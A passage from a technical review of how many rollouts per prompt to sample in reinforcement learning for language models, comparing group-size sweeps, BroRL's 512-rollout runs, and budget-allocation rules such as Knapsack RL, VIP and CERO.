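Cheng and colleagues tested whether larger groups help because they give a more accurate baseline. They trained with groups of 64, with groups of 256, and with a hybrid that computed advantages from 256 rollouts but used a random 64 of them for the update. The hybrid did about as well as the groups of 64, and the full groups of 256 did better than both, so a more accurate baseline adds little at these sizes. Cheng and colleagues attribute the gains to broader exploration, meaning that the model learns from a wider range of answers. But the full groups also average the gradient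 over four times as many rollouts, and the experiment does not separate these two effects.

### Smaller sweeps

Tan and colleagues tried groups of 4, 8, 16 and 32 with the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B. Groups of 32 gave the lowest error for a given number of training problems. For a given amount of computation, small groups were better at low budgets and large ones at high budgets. This is the same pattern Cheng and colleagues found, but over a much narrower range.

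Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, compared just two group sizes, 5 and 64, on a one-billion-parameter model. To sort grade-school math problems by difficulty, they had the model answer each one 64 times. They put 10,000 problems with at least 16 right answers in an easy set and 10,000 with at most 8 in a hard set. They then trained until accuracy stopped improving.

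Groups of five and groups of 64 reached similar final accuracy on both sets. The model learned more from each problem with groups of 64, but needed much less computation to reach comparable accuracy with groups of five. This reduction in computation was largest for pass@8 on the hard set, where large groups might have been expected to help most. Late in training, groups of 64 caught up with groups of five on pass@1 and sometimes did better.

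Sweeps over a narrow range usually find small differences:

- On programming problems, *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) reports final accuracies of 15.6%, 15.3% and 15.4% for groups of 8, 12 and 16.
- *Search-E1* (2026), which trains a three-billion-parameter model to answer questions with a search tool, used groups of five. Raising the size to eight added 0.1 points and took 46% more time.
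- In the *C-GRPO* comparison on grade-school mathematics, accuracy rose from 52.8% with groups of 8 to 54.2% with 16, 54.8% with 32 and 55.3% with 128. The whole increase is smaller than the gaps of about four points that the paper itself treats as comparable to the error of a single run.

These differences could easily be noise. The sweeps could also have missed a gain in coverage, because most report only average accuracy. *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) tested groups of 4, 8 and 16 with a different training algorithm, keeping the number of updates at 8,000. Going from 4 to 16 raised pass@1 by only 0.37 points but pass@32 by 1.93 points. This is weak evidence, because groups of 16 used four times as many rollouts in total as groups of 4 and each size was run only once, but it agrees with the best@4 results on the Hard set.

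### Are two rollouts enough?

Wu argues for groups of two, the smallest size that can include both a success and a failure. The argument starts from a resemblance between GRPO and Direct Preference Optimization, which trains a model on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. A group of two with one success and one failure is such a pair. In the first version of the paper, Wu reported that groups of two performed on par with groups of 16. In the revised version, Wu reported that they kept 98.1% of the performance.

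Without division by the standard deviation, the average update from a group of n answers is (1 − 1/n) times the true gradient, so group size changes the update's length and noise but not its average direction. With the division, a pair has a multiplier of 0.5 when it contains one success and one failure. This happens with probability 2p(1−p), where p is the prompt's success rate, so the average multiplier is p(1−p). At a 50% success rate, that is 0.25, about half of the 0.48 for a group of 16, but a pair requires only an eighth as many answers.

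Hard prompts do worse under this scheme. At a success rate of 1%, the average multiplier is 0.010 for a pair and 0.037 for a group of 16, so each visit to the prompt has about a quarter of the effect with a pair. Each rollout on these prompts still has more effect in a pair, which agrees with the earlier finding that small groups give more mixed groups for the same total number of rollouts. But Wu's comparison reduces that total. Two is 12.5% of 16, so the reported saving implies that both runs visited about the same number of prompts. After ten visits, a prompt with a 1% success rate has an 82% chance of never having produced a success with pairs, against 20% with groups of 16.

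*Search-E1* somewhat supports this worry. Cutting the group size from five to three lowered its result by 0.9 points, which the paper attributes to the many groups of three that were all failures or all successes. The IsoCompute sweep started at eight, so it did not test pairs. Wu's result suggests that 16 rollouts are often more than a prompt of medium difficulty needs, but it does not show that two are enough when most prompts are hard.

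### Why the results differ

The sweeps agree more than their headline results suggest. Tan, Bansal and their colleagues all found that models learn more from each problem when groups are larger. Their results and the IsoCompute curves also show that small groups are more compute-efficient early in training. The sweeps differ on whether small groups eventually fall behind. In Cheng and colleagues' runs, small groups levelled off lower than large ones, while in Bansal and colleagues' runs both sizes reached about the same level.

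The number of prompts per step may explain much of this. Bansal and colleagues used 512, so even with groups of five, each step had 2,560 rollouts. Cheng and colleagues' main comparison used 32 prompts, so a group size of 64 gave only 2,048. If larger groups help partly by making updates less noisy, they help less when each step already averages over hundreds of prompts. Cheng and colleagues found that the best group size was smaller with more prompts per step, falling to 16 at 1,024 prompts. But the Hard set's cap allows at most 16 at that number of prompts, so the experiment can't show whether a larger group would have done better.

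Other differences favoured small groups in Bansal and colleagues' runs. Their model was smaller and their problems were simpler, and their hard set included problems with success rates of up to 12.5%, twice the limit for Cheng and colleagues' Hard set. Correct formatting earned a partial score of 0.1, so a group of wrong answers could still produce a gradient, though only towards better formatting. Bansal and colleagues also used the same learning rate for both group sizes, whereas Cheng and colleagues raised it for larger batches.

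A second disagreement concerns whether the best size should depend on the budget at all. Zhou and colleagues conclude that it should not, because all three parts of their gradient error shrink at the same rate as the budget grows. If a step has R rollouts in total, the error has the form

(an + b + c/n) / R

where a, b and c depend on the model and the data. The error is smallest at n = √(c/a), and R has no effect on that value.

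Direct measurements support the idea that group size matters little to a single update when the total number of rollouts is fixed. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (2026) compared gradients from ordinary batches with a reference gradient from a much larger sample, using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two gradients point the same way. With 4,096 rollouts per batch, the similarity for groups of 16 was within 0.015 of that for the best group size in every setting, including mathematics problems and simulated control tasks.

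But the group size that gives the most accurate single update may not be the best for a whole run. When Cheng and colleagues fixed the rollouts per step at 8,192 on the Easy set, the best group size still rose with the number of updates. They think this is because smaller groups put more prompts in each step, so long runs repeat the dataset more often and overfit. Zhou and colleagues' formula for the error has no term for repeated data. On the Hard set, the best size varied without a clear trend, so the two accounts are harder to tell apart there.

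*Learning Without Critics?* (de Oliveira, Frujeri and colleagues, 2025) found that smaller groups worked better in classic control tasks such as balancing a pole. Its groups combined unrelated episodes instead of repeated attempts from the same starting point, so the comparison provides little evidence about sampling several answers to one prompt.

### Choosing a size for two budgets

Suppose someone trains a seven-billion-parameter model on 5,000 math problems of mixed difficulty, using 32 prompts per step. A small budget might be 256,000 rollouts, which would take about 175 hours on A100 chips at the speed of Li and colleagues' run. A large budget might be 8,192,000 rollouts, or about 5,600 hours at the same speed.

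| Budget | Group size | Updates | Passes through the data | Coverage at p = 0.05 | Coverage at p = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256,000 | 8 | 1,000 | 6.4 | 34% | 8% |
| 256,000 | 16 | 500 | 3.2 | 56% | 15% |
| 256,000 | 64 | 125 | 0.8 | 96% | 47% |
| 8,192,000 | 8 | 32,000 | 205 | 34% | 8% |
| 8,192,000 | 64 | 4,000 | 26 | 96% | 47% |
| 8,192,000 | 128 | 2,000 | 13 | over 99% | 72% |
| 8,192,000 | 512 | 500 | 3.2 | over 99% | 99% |

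For the small budget, a group size of eight is sensible. It allows 1,000 updates, whereas groups of 64 would allow only 125, too few to reach every problem once. Sixteen would also be reasonable, since choosing between eight and sixteen made little difference in the sweeps.

With the large budget, groups of eight would take the model through the dataset 205 times. Tan and colleagues found no significant harm from repeating data up to 25 times but clear overfitting at 100. Groups of 64 would repeat the data close to 25 times. Groups of 128 would stay well below that and still leave room for 2,000 updates, so 128 is a good starting point. If the model already solves most of the problems some of the time, the Easy results justify trying 256 or 512. If most of the problems resemble the Hard set and the goal is average accuracy, 64 is safer. The 500-problem experiment showed that larger groups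 don't make up for a dataset that is too small.

A short trial is a poor way to check the choice of group size for a long run, because small groups lead early on. A comparison over the first 256,000 rollouts would probably favour groups of eight even if groups of 128 would do better by the end. The trial needs to run until progress with the smaller groups has clearly flattened.

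## Sampling hundreds of answers for every prompt

A group of 8 or 16 rollouts will usually miss the rare right answer to a hard prompt. *BroRL* (Liu, Lu and colleagues at NVIDIA, 2025) gives a mathematical argument for much larger groups and compares groups of 512 with groups of 16 in a training run on a model whose progress had slowed.

The model came from earlier work by several of the same researchers. *ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) argued that reinforcement learning can extend what a model can solve if training lasts long enough. A second version of the recipe trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for 3,000 steps, with 16 rollouts per prompt. Like GRPO, this version subtracts the group's mean reward from each rollout's reward, and it discards silent groups before the update.

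### How rewarding one right answer can hurt another

The argument for large groups concerns a much simpler task, in which the model picks a single token from its vocabulary and every token is either right or wrong. The trainer samples N tokens, rewards the right ones, penalises the wrong ones and makes one small update. Liu and colleagues ask whether Q, the total probability of all the right tokens, goes up. They prove that the change in Q is

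(η/N) × [ (R₊ − S)(1 − Q)A + (S − R₋)QB + S(QU₋ − (1 − Q)U₊) ]

Here η is the step size, and R₊ and R₋ are the rewards for right and wrong tokens. S is the sum of reward times probability over the sampled tokens. A and B are the sums of squared probabilities for the sampled right and sampled wrong tokens, and U₊ and U₋ are the same sums for the unsampled right and unsampled wrong tokens.

The parts containing A and B are never negative, because S always lies between R₋ and R₊. Raising the probability of a sampled right token and lowering that of a sampled wrong one both move probability from wrong tokens to right ones. The part containing U₊ and U₋ can have either sign.

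Rewarding a right token can make the model less likely to answer correctly if another right token goes unsampled. Suppose one right token has a probability of 50%, another right token has 10%, and four wrong tokens have 10% each. The trainer samples only the 10% right token and gives it a reward of 1. The update raises that token's score and lowers all the others, and it lowers the 50% token's score most because more probable tokens are lowered more. For every 0.011 of probability that the sampled token gains, the 50% token loses 0.015 and the wrong tokens gain a total of 0.004. If the sample had also included the 50% token, the total probability of the right tokens would have risen.

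Larger samples make such misses rarer. With N samples, a token with probability p contributes p²(1−p)^N to the unsampled sums on average. If the token's probability is 1%, this average is 85% of p² with 16 samples and 0.6% with 512. If its probability is 0.01%, the average is still 95% of p² with 512 samples.

The result is harder to apply to long answers. There are so many possible answers of several thousand tokens, nearly all with a tiny probability, that 512 rollouts miss almost all of them. The theorem also gives each token its own adjustable score, whereas a language model uses the same parameters for every answer. An update towards one correct solution may therefore make similar, unsampled solutions more likely, or lower the success rate on another prompt. The theorem also uses raw rewards, without subtracting the group mean, so it doesn't describe the silent groups that GRPO produces.

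Liu and colleagues also simulated the one-token task with a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, 10,000 of them right. They trained for 1,000 steps with 4, 8, 16, 512 or 51,200 samples per step, this time subtracting the average reward. With more samples, the total probability of the right tokens grew faster, and a larger share of those tokens gained probability. Some right tokens lost probability when the sample was small, but none did when it was very large. This supports the claim that more sampling makes each update safer. But every run had the same number of steps, so the largest used 12,800 times as many samples as the smallest, and the simulation can't show whether large groups make better use of a fixed budget.

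### Continuing a stalled model

For the real test, Liu and colleagues continued training the 3,000-step model in two ways on 64 Nvidia H100 chips. One run kept the old setting of 512 prompts per step with 16 rollouts each. The other used 128 prompts with 512 rollouts each. They measured average accuracy on mathematics, programming and Reasoning Gym, a collection of puzzles and other reasoning tasks:

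| Rollouts per prompt | Extra steps | Answers generated | Hours | Math | Code | Reasoning Gym |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0 | 0 | 0 | 61.69 | 52.00 | 61.29 |
| 16 | 225 | 4.4 million | 56.3 | 62.08 | 52.26 | 62.10 |
| 16 | 535 | 10.4 million | 133.8 | 62.02 | 52.74 | 61.45 |
| 512 | 107 | 11.2 million | 98.1 | 62.62 | 53.31 | 62.71 |
| 512 | 134 | 14.1 million | 122.8 | 62.85 | 53.48 | 62.82 |
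| 512 | 191 | 20.0 million | 173.8 | 63.03 | 54.20 | 63.09 |

The fairest comparison by number of answers is between 10.4 million sampled in groups of 16 and 11.2 million in groups of 512. With groups of 512, scores were 0.60 points higher on math, 0.57 on code and 1.26 on Reasoning Gym, and the run took 36 fewer hours. The closest comparison by time is between 133.8 hours with groups of 16 and 122.8 hours with groups of 512. Scores were then 0.83 points higher on math, 0.74 on code and 1.37 on Reasoning Gym with the larger groups, but this also took 35% more answers.

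These differences are small. The Reasoning Gym lead at similar sample counts halves, to 0.61 points, if the comparison uses the better of the two small-group checkpoints. Liu and colleagues also compared the two models problem by problem on more than 10,000 test items, after about 140 hours of training each. The large-group model's average success rate was 0.33 percentage points higher. A paired t-test gave a p-value below one in a million, so the difference between those two models is unlikely to come from the choice of test items. The test doesn't measure how much retraining both models with different random seeds would change the result. Liu and colleagues say they expected modest gains this late in training.

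The results vary by benchmark. Over the 191 extra steps, nearly all of the rise in the math average came from AIME 2024, which has only 30 questions and where the score rose from 49.58 to 57.50. On two other math benchmarks, AMC and MATH, both runs ended slightly below the starting model, and on the games in Reasoning Gym all three models scored about 26. Liu and colleagues suggest that 512 rollouts may be too few for some of the harder problems. That could explain the results on the games, but on MATH the more likely reason is that the starting model already scored 92% and had little room to improve. The programming results are more convincing because scores rose on all four benchmarks, by 1.6 to 3.1 points.

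It is also unclear whether the model had fully stopped improving. NVIDIA's *Scaling LLM Reinforcement Learning with Prolonged Training Using ProRL v2* had presented the same recipe as giving sustained gains past 3,000 steps. A later NVIDIA post, *Breaking Through Reinforcement Learning Training Limits with Scaling Rollouts in BroRL*, includes scores from step 2,000. Over the next thousand steps, math rose by 1.55 points, code by 0.57 and Reasoning Gym by 2.23. The evidence for a plateau is therefore mostly the 535-step continuation with groups of 16, in which math and Reasoning Gym rose and then slipped while code kept improving.

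The same post extends the large-group run to 419 steps and 393.9 hours. Its scores rose further, to 63.66 on math, 56.64 on code and 63.40 on Reasoning Gym. NVIDIA reports no small-group run of that length, and the post compares this model with one trained for about a third of the time.

### What else changed with the group size

Moving from 512 prompts with 16 rollouts each to 128 prompts with 512 rollouts each also raised the number of answers per step from 8,192 to 65,536. A larger batch can help by itself, since averaging over more answers makes an update less noisy. Liu and colleagues didn't train with 4,096 prompts and 16 rollouts each, which would also have used 65,536 answers per step and so separated the effect of batch size from that of rollouts per prompt. They also acknowledge that comparing only 16 and 512 rollouts can't locate the point of diminishing returns, and suggest trying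 64, 256 and 1,024.

Discarding silent groups also means the two runs train on different amounts of data. With groups of 16, 41% of the generated answers belonged to mixed groups and reached the optimiser, compared with 62% for groups of 512. In the comparison at similar sample counts, the small-group run therefore trained on about 4.4 million answers and the large-group run on about 7.0 million. The extra data might account for some of the large-group run's lead, but probably not all of it, because the small-group run's math score didn't improve when its training data grew from 1.8 million answers to 4.4 million.

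The rise from 41% to 62% in the share of useful answers makes large groups look more efficient than they are, because a group with one success and 511 failures counts as 512 useful answers even though most of the failures add little. There were about 26 mixed groups (those with both successes and failures) per thousand generated answers at a group size of 16, but only 1.2 at 512. The large groups also left 38% of answers unused, because many prompts still had 512 successes or 512 failures. For a prompt with 512 failures, the 95% upper limit on the success rate is about 0.6%.

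In *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether group size matters when the number of answers per step is fixed. They trained Qwen3-30B-A3B, a 30-billion-parameter model that uses about three billion parameters for each token. Groups of 8 on 128 prompts gave nearly the same learning curve as groups of 16 on 64 prompts, and groups of 8 on 256 prompts nearly matched groups of 16 on 128. Learning seemed to depend on the total number of answers per step.

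This is some evidence that larger steps, rather than larger groups, produced part of the BroRL gain. But the evidence covers only groups of 8 and 16. The trainers had also removed problems that the model always or never solved, favoured those with success rates near one half, and counted only answers from groups that contained both correct and incorrect ones. On such data, large groups have little chance of finding successes that small ones miss.

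Bansal, Mohri and colleagues similarly found, in *Critical Batch Size for LLM Policy Optimization*, that most of the noise in the gradient came from differences between answers to the same prompt, so the total number of rollouts mattered more than how a trainer divided them. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) suggests that the division matters more than this. It compares one rollout for each of many prompts with eight rollouts for each of an eighth as many prompts, using equally accurate baselines, and reports that the gradient was noisier with fewer prompts. If differences between prompts dominate, cutting the number of prompts from 512 to 128 makes the gradient noticeably noisier.

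The IsoCompute sweep is still the nearest independent test of very large groups. Its results support *BroRL*'s finding that such groups can help late in a long run, at least on easy problems. The plain-language summary of *BroRL* for the ICML conference similarly limits its recommendation to exploring more broadly once ordinary training stalls.

### Why more answers at once can cost less each

Groups of 512 produced 72.4 answers per second, compared with 36.5 for groups of 16 on the same hardware. A chip has to read the model's weights from memory to generate a token, but one read can serve every answer in progress. With few answers in progress, the chip spends most of its time waiting for the weights, so adding more takes little extra time until arithmetic becomes the bottleneck.

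That saving depends on how many answers are in progress, and it is just as large when they all belong to different prompts. Li, Wang and colleagues showed this with an internal Tencent model, sampling only one answer per prompt. When they raised the batch from 256 answers to 1,024, collection time grew from 39 seconds to 68, a 2.29-fold increase in throughput. The BroRL runs differed by a factor of eight in answers per step, so much of their speed-up may also come from having more answers in progress.

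Sampling the same prompt repeatedly does save some computation, because the chip can process the prompt once, store the result and reuse it for every answer. For a 200-token prompt with 8,000-token answers, a group of 16 already cuts the prompt's share to 12.5 tokens per answer. A group of 512 cuts it to 0.4, which saves about another 0.15% of the tokens. The saving would be far larger for long documents with short answers.

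Faster generation also shortens only part of the run. Overall, the run with groups of 16 produced about 78,000 answers per hour and the run with groups of 512 produced about 114,000, roughly 1.5 times as many. If the reported generation speeds held throughout, generation took about 79 of the 134 hours with groups of 16 and 43 of the 98 hours with groups of 512, which leaves about 55 hours for everything else in each run.

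Larger batches help only up to a point. Li, Wang and colleagues kept the group size at 8 and measured the time Qwen3-30B-A3B needed to reach 77% on AIME problems. Going from 128 prompts per step to 1,024 cut this time from 11.9 hours to 8.4. At 2,048 prompts it rose to 14.7 hours, because the model needed 60% more answers to reach the same score. The gains also depended on adjusting the learning rate. Without that adjustment, just doubling the batch raised the time to 16.9 hours.

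Long answers reduce the hardware advantage because the chip must store intermediate results for every token of every unfinished answer. If 40 gigabytes are free and each token takes 50 kilobytes, the chip can work on 200 answers of 4,000 tokens at once, but only 25 answers of 32,000 tokens. Most of a group of 512 answers would have to wait.

Tasks with many turns add delays unrelated to reading weights. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), a report on one of NVIDIA's open models, describes a software engineering stage in which every rollout starts its own container, edits code over many turns and runs tests. NVIDIA moved these tasks to a separate stage because their slow rollouts and long contexts held up the shorter tasks. Rollouts for the same task share only the opening prompt, since each soon builds up its own history of commands and results.

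### Group sizes in later training runs

NVIDIA has used groups much smaller than 512 for the main reinforcement learning of its later models. Nemotron 3 Super used 16 rollouts for each of 256 prompts, or 4,096 per step. *Nemotron 3 Nano Omni* (2026) reports the same group size and total for a model that also handles images, video and audio. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) doubles the total to 8,192 but keeps 16 rollouts per prompt, and *Nemotron 3.5 Bolt E4B 4GB* (2026) uses eight rollouts for each of 32 prompts to train a small conversational model.

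The company behind BroRL continued to train with ordinary group sizes. The reports don't compare these with larger groups, so they don't show that larger groups would fail. One plausible reason for the choice is the variety of tasks. Nemotron 3 Super was trained on 21 kinds of task at once, because training on one kind made the model much worse at others. With 512 rollouts per prompt, the 4,096 rollouts in each step would have covered only eight prompts, too few to include every kind of task.

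Researchers have used larger groups where rollouts take little compute. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained models to solve mazes with between 4 and 128 rollouts per prompt. With four rollouts, runs with small batches could collapse. Training with 128 rollouts and 256 mazes per step took too much compute to repeat for every method in the comparison, so the 128-rollout runs used 32 mazes per step.

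For software repair, even eight attempts can be a large group. *SWE-growth* (2026) doubled the attempts per task from four to eight and found only modest gains. More tasks had both successes and failures, but the proportion of tasks that met the method's criteria for useful training tasks hardly changed.

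## Dividing a fixed budget by predicted success rate

A trainer who can predict each prompt's success rate can give some prompts more rollouts than others without raising the total. In a batch of 256 prompts with eight rollouts each, cutting 100 mastered prompts from eight rollouts to two frees 600 rollouts for the rest. To divide the budget before sampling, the trainer estimates p for each prompt, puts a value on every possible number of rollouts, and then looks for the division with the highest total value. The choice of value matters most, because it determines whether a hard prompt ends up with more rollouts or fewer. (Reinforce-Ada and DARS, which the next section covers, sample first and decide afterwards how much more to sample.)

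### What a rollout is worth in Knapsack RL

The classical knapsack problem asks which items to pack into a bag of limited capacity so that their total value is as high as possible. In *Knapsack RL*, Li and colleagues treat each pairing of a prompt with a number of rollouts as an item. The number of rollouts is the item's weight, and the rollout budget is the capacity of the bag. The value of giving n rollouts to a prompt with success rate p is

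value = (1 − pⁿ − (1−p)ⁿ) × p(1−p)²

The first factor is signal coverage, the chance that the group is mixed. The second estimates how much one update would raise the success rate if the group is mixed.

The second factor comes from a simplified model that chooses from a fixed list of answers, only one of them right, and has a separate adjustable score for each. One gradient step towards the right answer raises its score by 1−p. Each unit of score raises its probability by about p(1−p), so the gain in probability is about p(1−p)². The step also lowers the scores of the wrong answers, which adds p times the sum of their squared probabilities to the gain. Li and colleagues drop this term as too small to matter.

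Dropping the term is reasonable when the model's mistakes are spread over many different answers, and a simulation with 100 answers closely matched the formula. It is less reasonable when the model often repeats the same mistake. If the right answer and a single wrong answer each have a probability of 50%, the dropped term is 0.125, as large as the remaining term.

The estimated gain is highest at a success rate of p = 1/3, where it is 0.148. It is larger for hard prompts than for easy ones: 0.081 at a 10% success rate, but only 0.009 at 90%. However, it falls towards zero as p does, and at a 1% success rate it is 0.0098, about a fifteenth of the maximum.

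More rollouts can make up for a less favourable success rate, up to a point. Li and colleagues give three combinations with about the same value: four rollouts at p = 0.35, eight at p = 0.52 and 16 at p = 0.19. Once coverage is close to 100%, further rollouts add almost no value, because the formula does not depend on how many successes a mixed group contains.

### Finding the best division

Each prompt must get at least two rollouts and at most 128. Li and colleagues then find the best division by dynamic programming, which works through the prompts one at a time. For every possible amount of budget b, it stores the highest total value that the first i prompts can reach:

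best(i, b) = maximum over n of [best(i−1, b−n) + value(n, pᵢ)]

With 256 prompts, 2,048 rollouts and 127 choices for each prompt, this takes at most about 67 million comparisons, which a compiled program finishes in one or two seconds. The upper limit of 128 is mainly there to keep the calculation fast. A trainer can get the same answer more simply by starting every prompt at two rollouts and handing out the rest one by one, each time to the prompt whose value rises most. This works because each rollout after the second adds less coverage than the one before.

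The formula gives a value of zero to any prompt with an estimated success rate of exactly 0 or 1. Prompts at 1 get the minimum of two rollouts, in case the estimate is wrong. For prompts at 0, Li and colleagues add a fallback rule. They calculate how many rollouts the other prompts need for a good chance of a mixed group, then divide the rest among the prompts at 0.

Li and colleagues give an example with eight prompts and 64 rollouts. The model always solves six of the prompts, solves one 90% of the time and has never solved the last. With the fallback, the unsolved prompt gets 29 rollouts and the 90% prompt gets 23. Without it, the unsolved prompt gets two and the 90% prompt gets 50. The hardest prompts therefore get their extra rollouts from the fallback rather than from the value formula. When Li and colleagues removed the fallback from training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's scores fluctuated widely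 and ended lower.

The fallback works only if there are mastered prompts to take rollouts from. Late in the diagnostic run described earlier, about 40% of groups were all successes and 20% were all failures. In a batch of 256, cutting rollouts from eight to two for each of the roughly 102 mastered prompts would free about 610 rollouts, or 12 more for each of the 51 unsolved prompts. A prompt with a 1% success rate would then have an 18% chance of a mixed group, up from 8%. Near the start of that run, nearly all groups were all failures, so there were almost no rollouts to redistribute and each unsolved prompt would still have received about eight.

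Unequal groups also make it harder to divide work between processors. If one processor handles a prompt with 90 rollouts while another handles a prompt with two, the second soon sits idle. Li and colleagues therefore treat every rollout as a separate job and send the jobs to processors at random. This loses some of the benefit of processing a prompt once for all its answers, so for long prompts they suggest packing whole prompts into batches of roughly equal size.

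### Reducing noise instead

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Rollout Allocation for Online Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, divide the budget to make the gradient less noisy. Their method is called VIP, for variance-informed predictive allocation. They work out the variance that a prompt contributes under two relatives of GRPO. RLOO compares each rollout with the average of the others in its group, and Dr. GRPO uses the full group average but leaves out the division by the standard deviation:

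RLOO: 4σ²p(1−p) / (n−1)

Dr. GRPO: 4σ²p(1−p)(n−1) / n²

Here σ² measures how much the size of the gradient varies between answers to the same prompt. The 4 appears because Nguyen and colleagues score wrong answers as −1 instead of 0. In their experiments they assume σ² is the same for every prompt, so only p(1−p) differs between prompts.

For RLOO, the division that minimises the total variance has a simple form:

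n = 1 + c√(p(1−p))

The constant c makes the numbers add up to the budget. Dr. GRPO has no equally simple formula, but a short numerical search finds its division, which is similar. Rounding then turns the results into whole numbers.

Low variance can also mean that the model learns nothing from a prompt. If every answer to a prompt fails, its gradient is always zero, so it has no variance. The prompt therefore counts as perfectly measured and gets only the minimum number of rollouts. The Dr. GRPO formula even gives zero variance for a single rollout, since a group of one never produces a gradient. Nguyen and colleagues avoid single-rollout groups by requiring at least three rollouts per prompt.

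Their derivation also assumes that an answer's correctness is unrelated to the size of its gradient. Tests on 600 questions at three points in training found no significant correlation between the two. But under this assumption, the quantity they analyse averages zero for every prompt. The analysis therefore describes only the noise in the update and has no term for how much the model learns from it.

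### Four prompts and 32 rollouts

Suppose a batch has four prompts with exactly known success rates of 1%, 20%, 50% and 95%. The table compares three ways to divide 32 rollouts among them, using the Knapsack value, VIP's rule for RLOO, and a rule that gives each prompt rollouts in proportion to 1/p. Every prompt gets at least two rollouts. The last two columns show the expected number of mixed groups and the expected share of rollouts in those groups.

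| Rule | p = 0.01 | p = 0.2 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.95 | Mixed groups | Rollouts in mixed groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 2.24 | 56% |
| Knapsack value | 2 | 19 | 9 | 2 | 2.10 | 87% |
| Variance | 3 | 10 | 13 | 6 | 2.19 | 74% |
| Inverse p | 26 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1.15 | 24% |

(VIP's rule for Dr. GRPO gives 3, 11, 13 and 5.)

Both published rules give the 1% prompt fewer rollouts than an equal division would. Under the Knapsack value, a third rollout on the 1% prompt would add about 0.0001, while the nineteenth rollout on the 20% prompt adds 0.0005. With two rollouts, the 1% prompt has a 2% chance of producing a mixed group.

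The inverse-p rule instead favors prompts with low predicted success rates. Without the minimum of two rollouts per prompt, it would give 30 rollouts to the 1% prompt, one each to the next two and none to the last, so only the 1% prompt could produce a mixed group. Even with 30 rollouts, its chance of doing so would be only 26%. However the trainer divides a single batch of this size, a 1% prompt won't reliably produce a mixed group.

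The Knapsack value is meant to produce the largest immediate rise in success rates, and the variance rule is meant to produce the most accurate update. The inverse-p rule gives every prompt the same expected number of successes, so it suits a trainer who wants to collect correct answers to hard problems. For solving as many prompts as possible at least once, the best division is 10, 14, 6 and 2, which gives the 1% prompt a little more than an equal share and leaves enough for the others.

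Simply maximising the number of mixed groups would not help the hardest prompt either. The best division would then be 2, 10, 6 and 14, which gives most of the extra rollouts to a prompt the model has nearly mastered. The factor p(1−p)² prevents this by giving a rare failure on an easy prompt much less weight than a success on a harder one.

Neither published rule accounts for how valuable a hard prompt might become. If training raises a prompt's success rate from 1% to 33%, its Knapsack value goes from nearly the lowest to the highest, but the value at 1% reflects only the next update. Whether the early rollouts are worthwhile depends on how quickly the prompt's success rate rises after its first few successes, which neither formula predicts.

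As with groups of 512, the share of useful rollouts overstates the benefit of adaptive allocation. In the table, allocating by the Knapsack value instead of equally raises that share from 56% to 87%, but the expected number of mixed groups falls slightly.

### Spreading the budget over a whole run

Knapsack RL and VIP divide each batch's budget separately. *CERO* (Zong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) plans the budget over the whole run, so a prompt that has already had many rollouts becomes less valuable. It groups CoBA-RL, another 2026 method, with Knapsack RL and VIP among the methods that allocate rollouts by an explicit estimate of training value.

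CERO appears to be a reworked version of *Cross-Epoch Adaptive Rollout Optimization for RL Post-Training*, a June 2026 paper by three of the same researchers that already used the name. Both versions value the total number of rollouts a prompt has received, z, with a curve that flattens as z grows:

value = 1 − exp(−c × q × z)

Here q is the prompt's estimated p(1−p), and c controls how soon the curve flattens. At p = 0.5, q is 0.25, and at p = 0.01 it is about 0.01. The harder prompt's curve is therefore about 1/25 as steep at the start, so this method also favours prompts of medium difficulty at first.

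Finding the best division over a whole run would require knowing in advance how every prompt's success rate will change. CERO instead keeps a running priority for each prompt and a shared threshold. Prompts whose priority exceeds the threshold are eligible for rollouts, and those that exceed it by the most come first. A prompt's priority falls after it gets more than its share of rollouts and rises while it waits. The threshold rises when the run is using rollouts faster than its average rate and falls when it is using them more slowly.

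The June version gives each prompt either the maximum number of rollouts or none at each pass through the data. In the October experiments, every selected prompt gets exactly eight rollouts, and the method varies which prompts it selects, how often it returns to them and how many prompts it uses in each step. It can therefore return to a hard prompt more or less often, but it never gives that prompt more than eight rollouts at once.

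Both papers prove that the total value stays close to the best possible as the run gets longer. The October version extends the proof to prompts whose q changes during training, though the guarantee weakens when q changes rapidly or the estimates are poor. These guarantees apply only to the chosen value curve, so they don't show that a division with a higher value produces a better model.

### Estimating success rates during training

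All these rules need a current estimate of p for every prompt. Li and colleagues give every prompt the same number of rollouts on the first pass, then use the success rate from each prompt's previous visit. With 17,917 prompts and 256 per step, that estimate is about 70 updates old. It is also coarse, because it comes from only eight rollouts.

These errors can give a hard prompt more rollouts than it would get if its success rate were known. In the example above, the 1% prompt gets two rollouts when the allocation uses its exact success rate. But eight rollouts on that prompt have a 92% chance of all failing, in which case its estimate is 0 and the fallback applies. If the other three prompts have estimates of 0.25, 0.5 and 1, they need about 14 rollouts in total for 90% coverage, which leaves about 18 for the 1% prompt.

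A single lucky success would instead raise the prompt's estimated success rate to 0.125. With the other estimates correct, the Knapsack value would then give it 13 rollouts, for a predicted 82% chance of a mixed group, when the real chance is 12%. Either error gives the prompt far more rollouts than the correct estimate would, so better estimates could reduce the number of rollouts that Knapsack RL gives to prompts with rare successes.

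The prompts with the fewest rollouts have the least reliable estimates. A prompt given the minimum of two rollouts can only have an estimate of 0, 0.5 or 1 the next time. If its true success rate has fallen from 100% to 70%, both rollouts will succeed 49% of the time, and the trainer will still treat the prompt as mastered.

Combining results from several visits reduces this noise. Both cross-epoch papers use a Beta distribution, which describes the plausible values of p using a count of successes and a count of failures. If both counts start at one, a prompt with 40 failures followed by four successes in eight attempts has an estimated p of 5/50, or 10%. If the model has just learned how to solve the prompt, the 50% success rate from the last eight attempts is much closer to the truth. The October version therefore gradually discounts old results, which lets the estimate adjust faster but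 makes it noisier.

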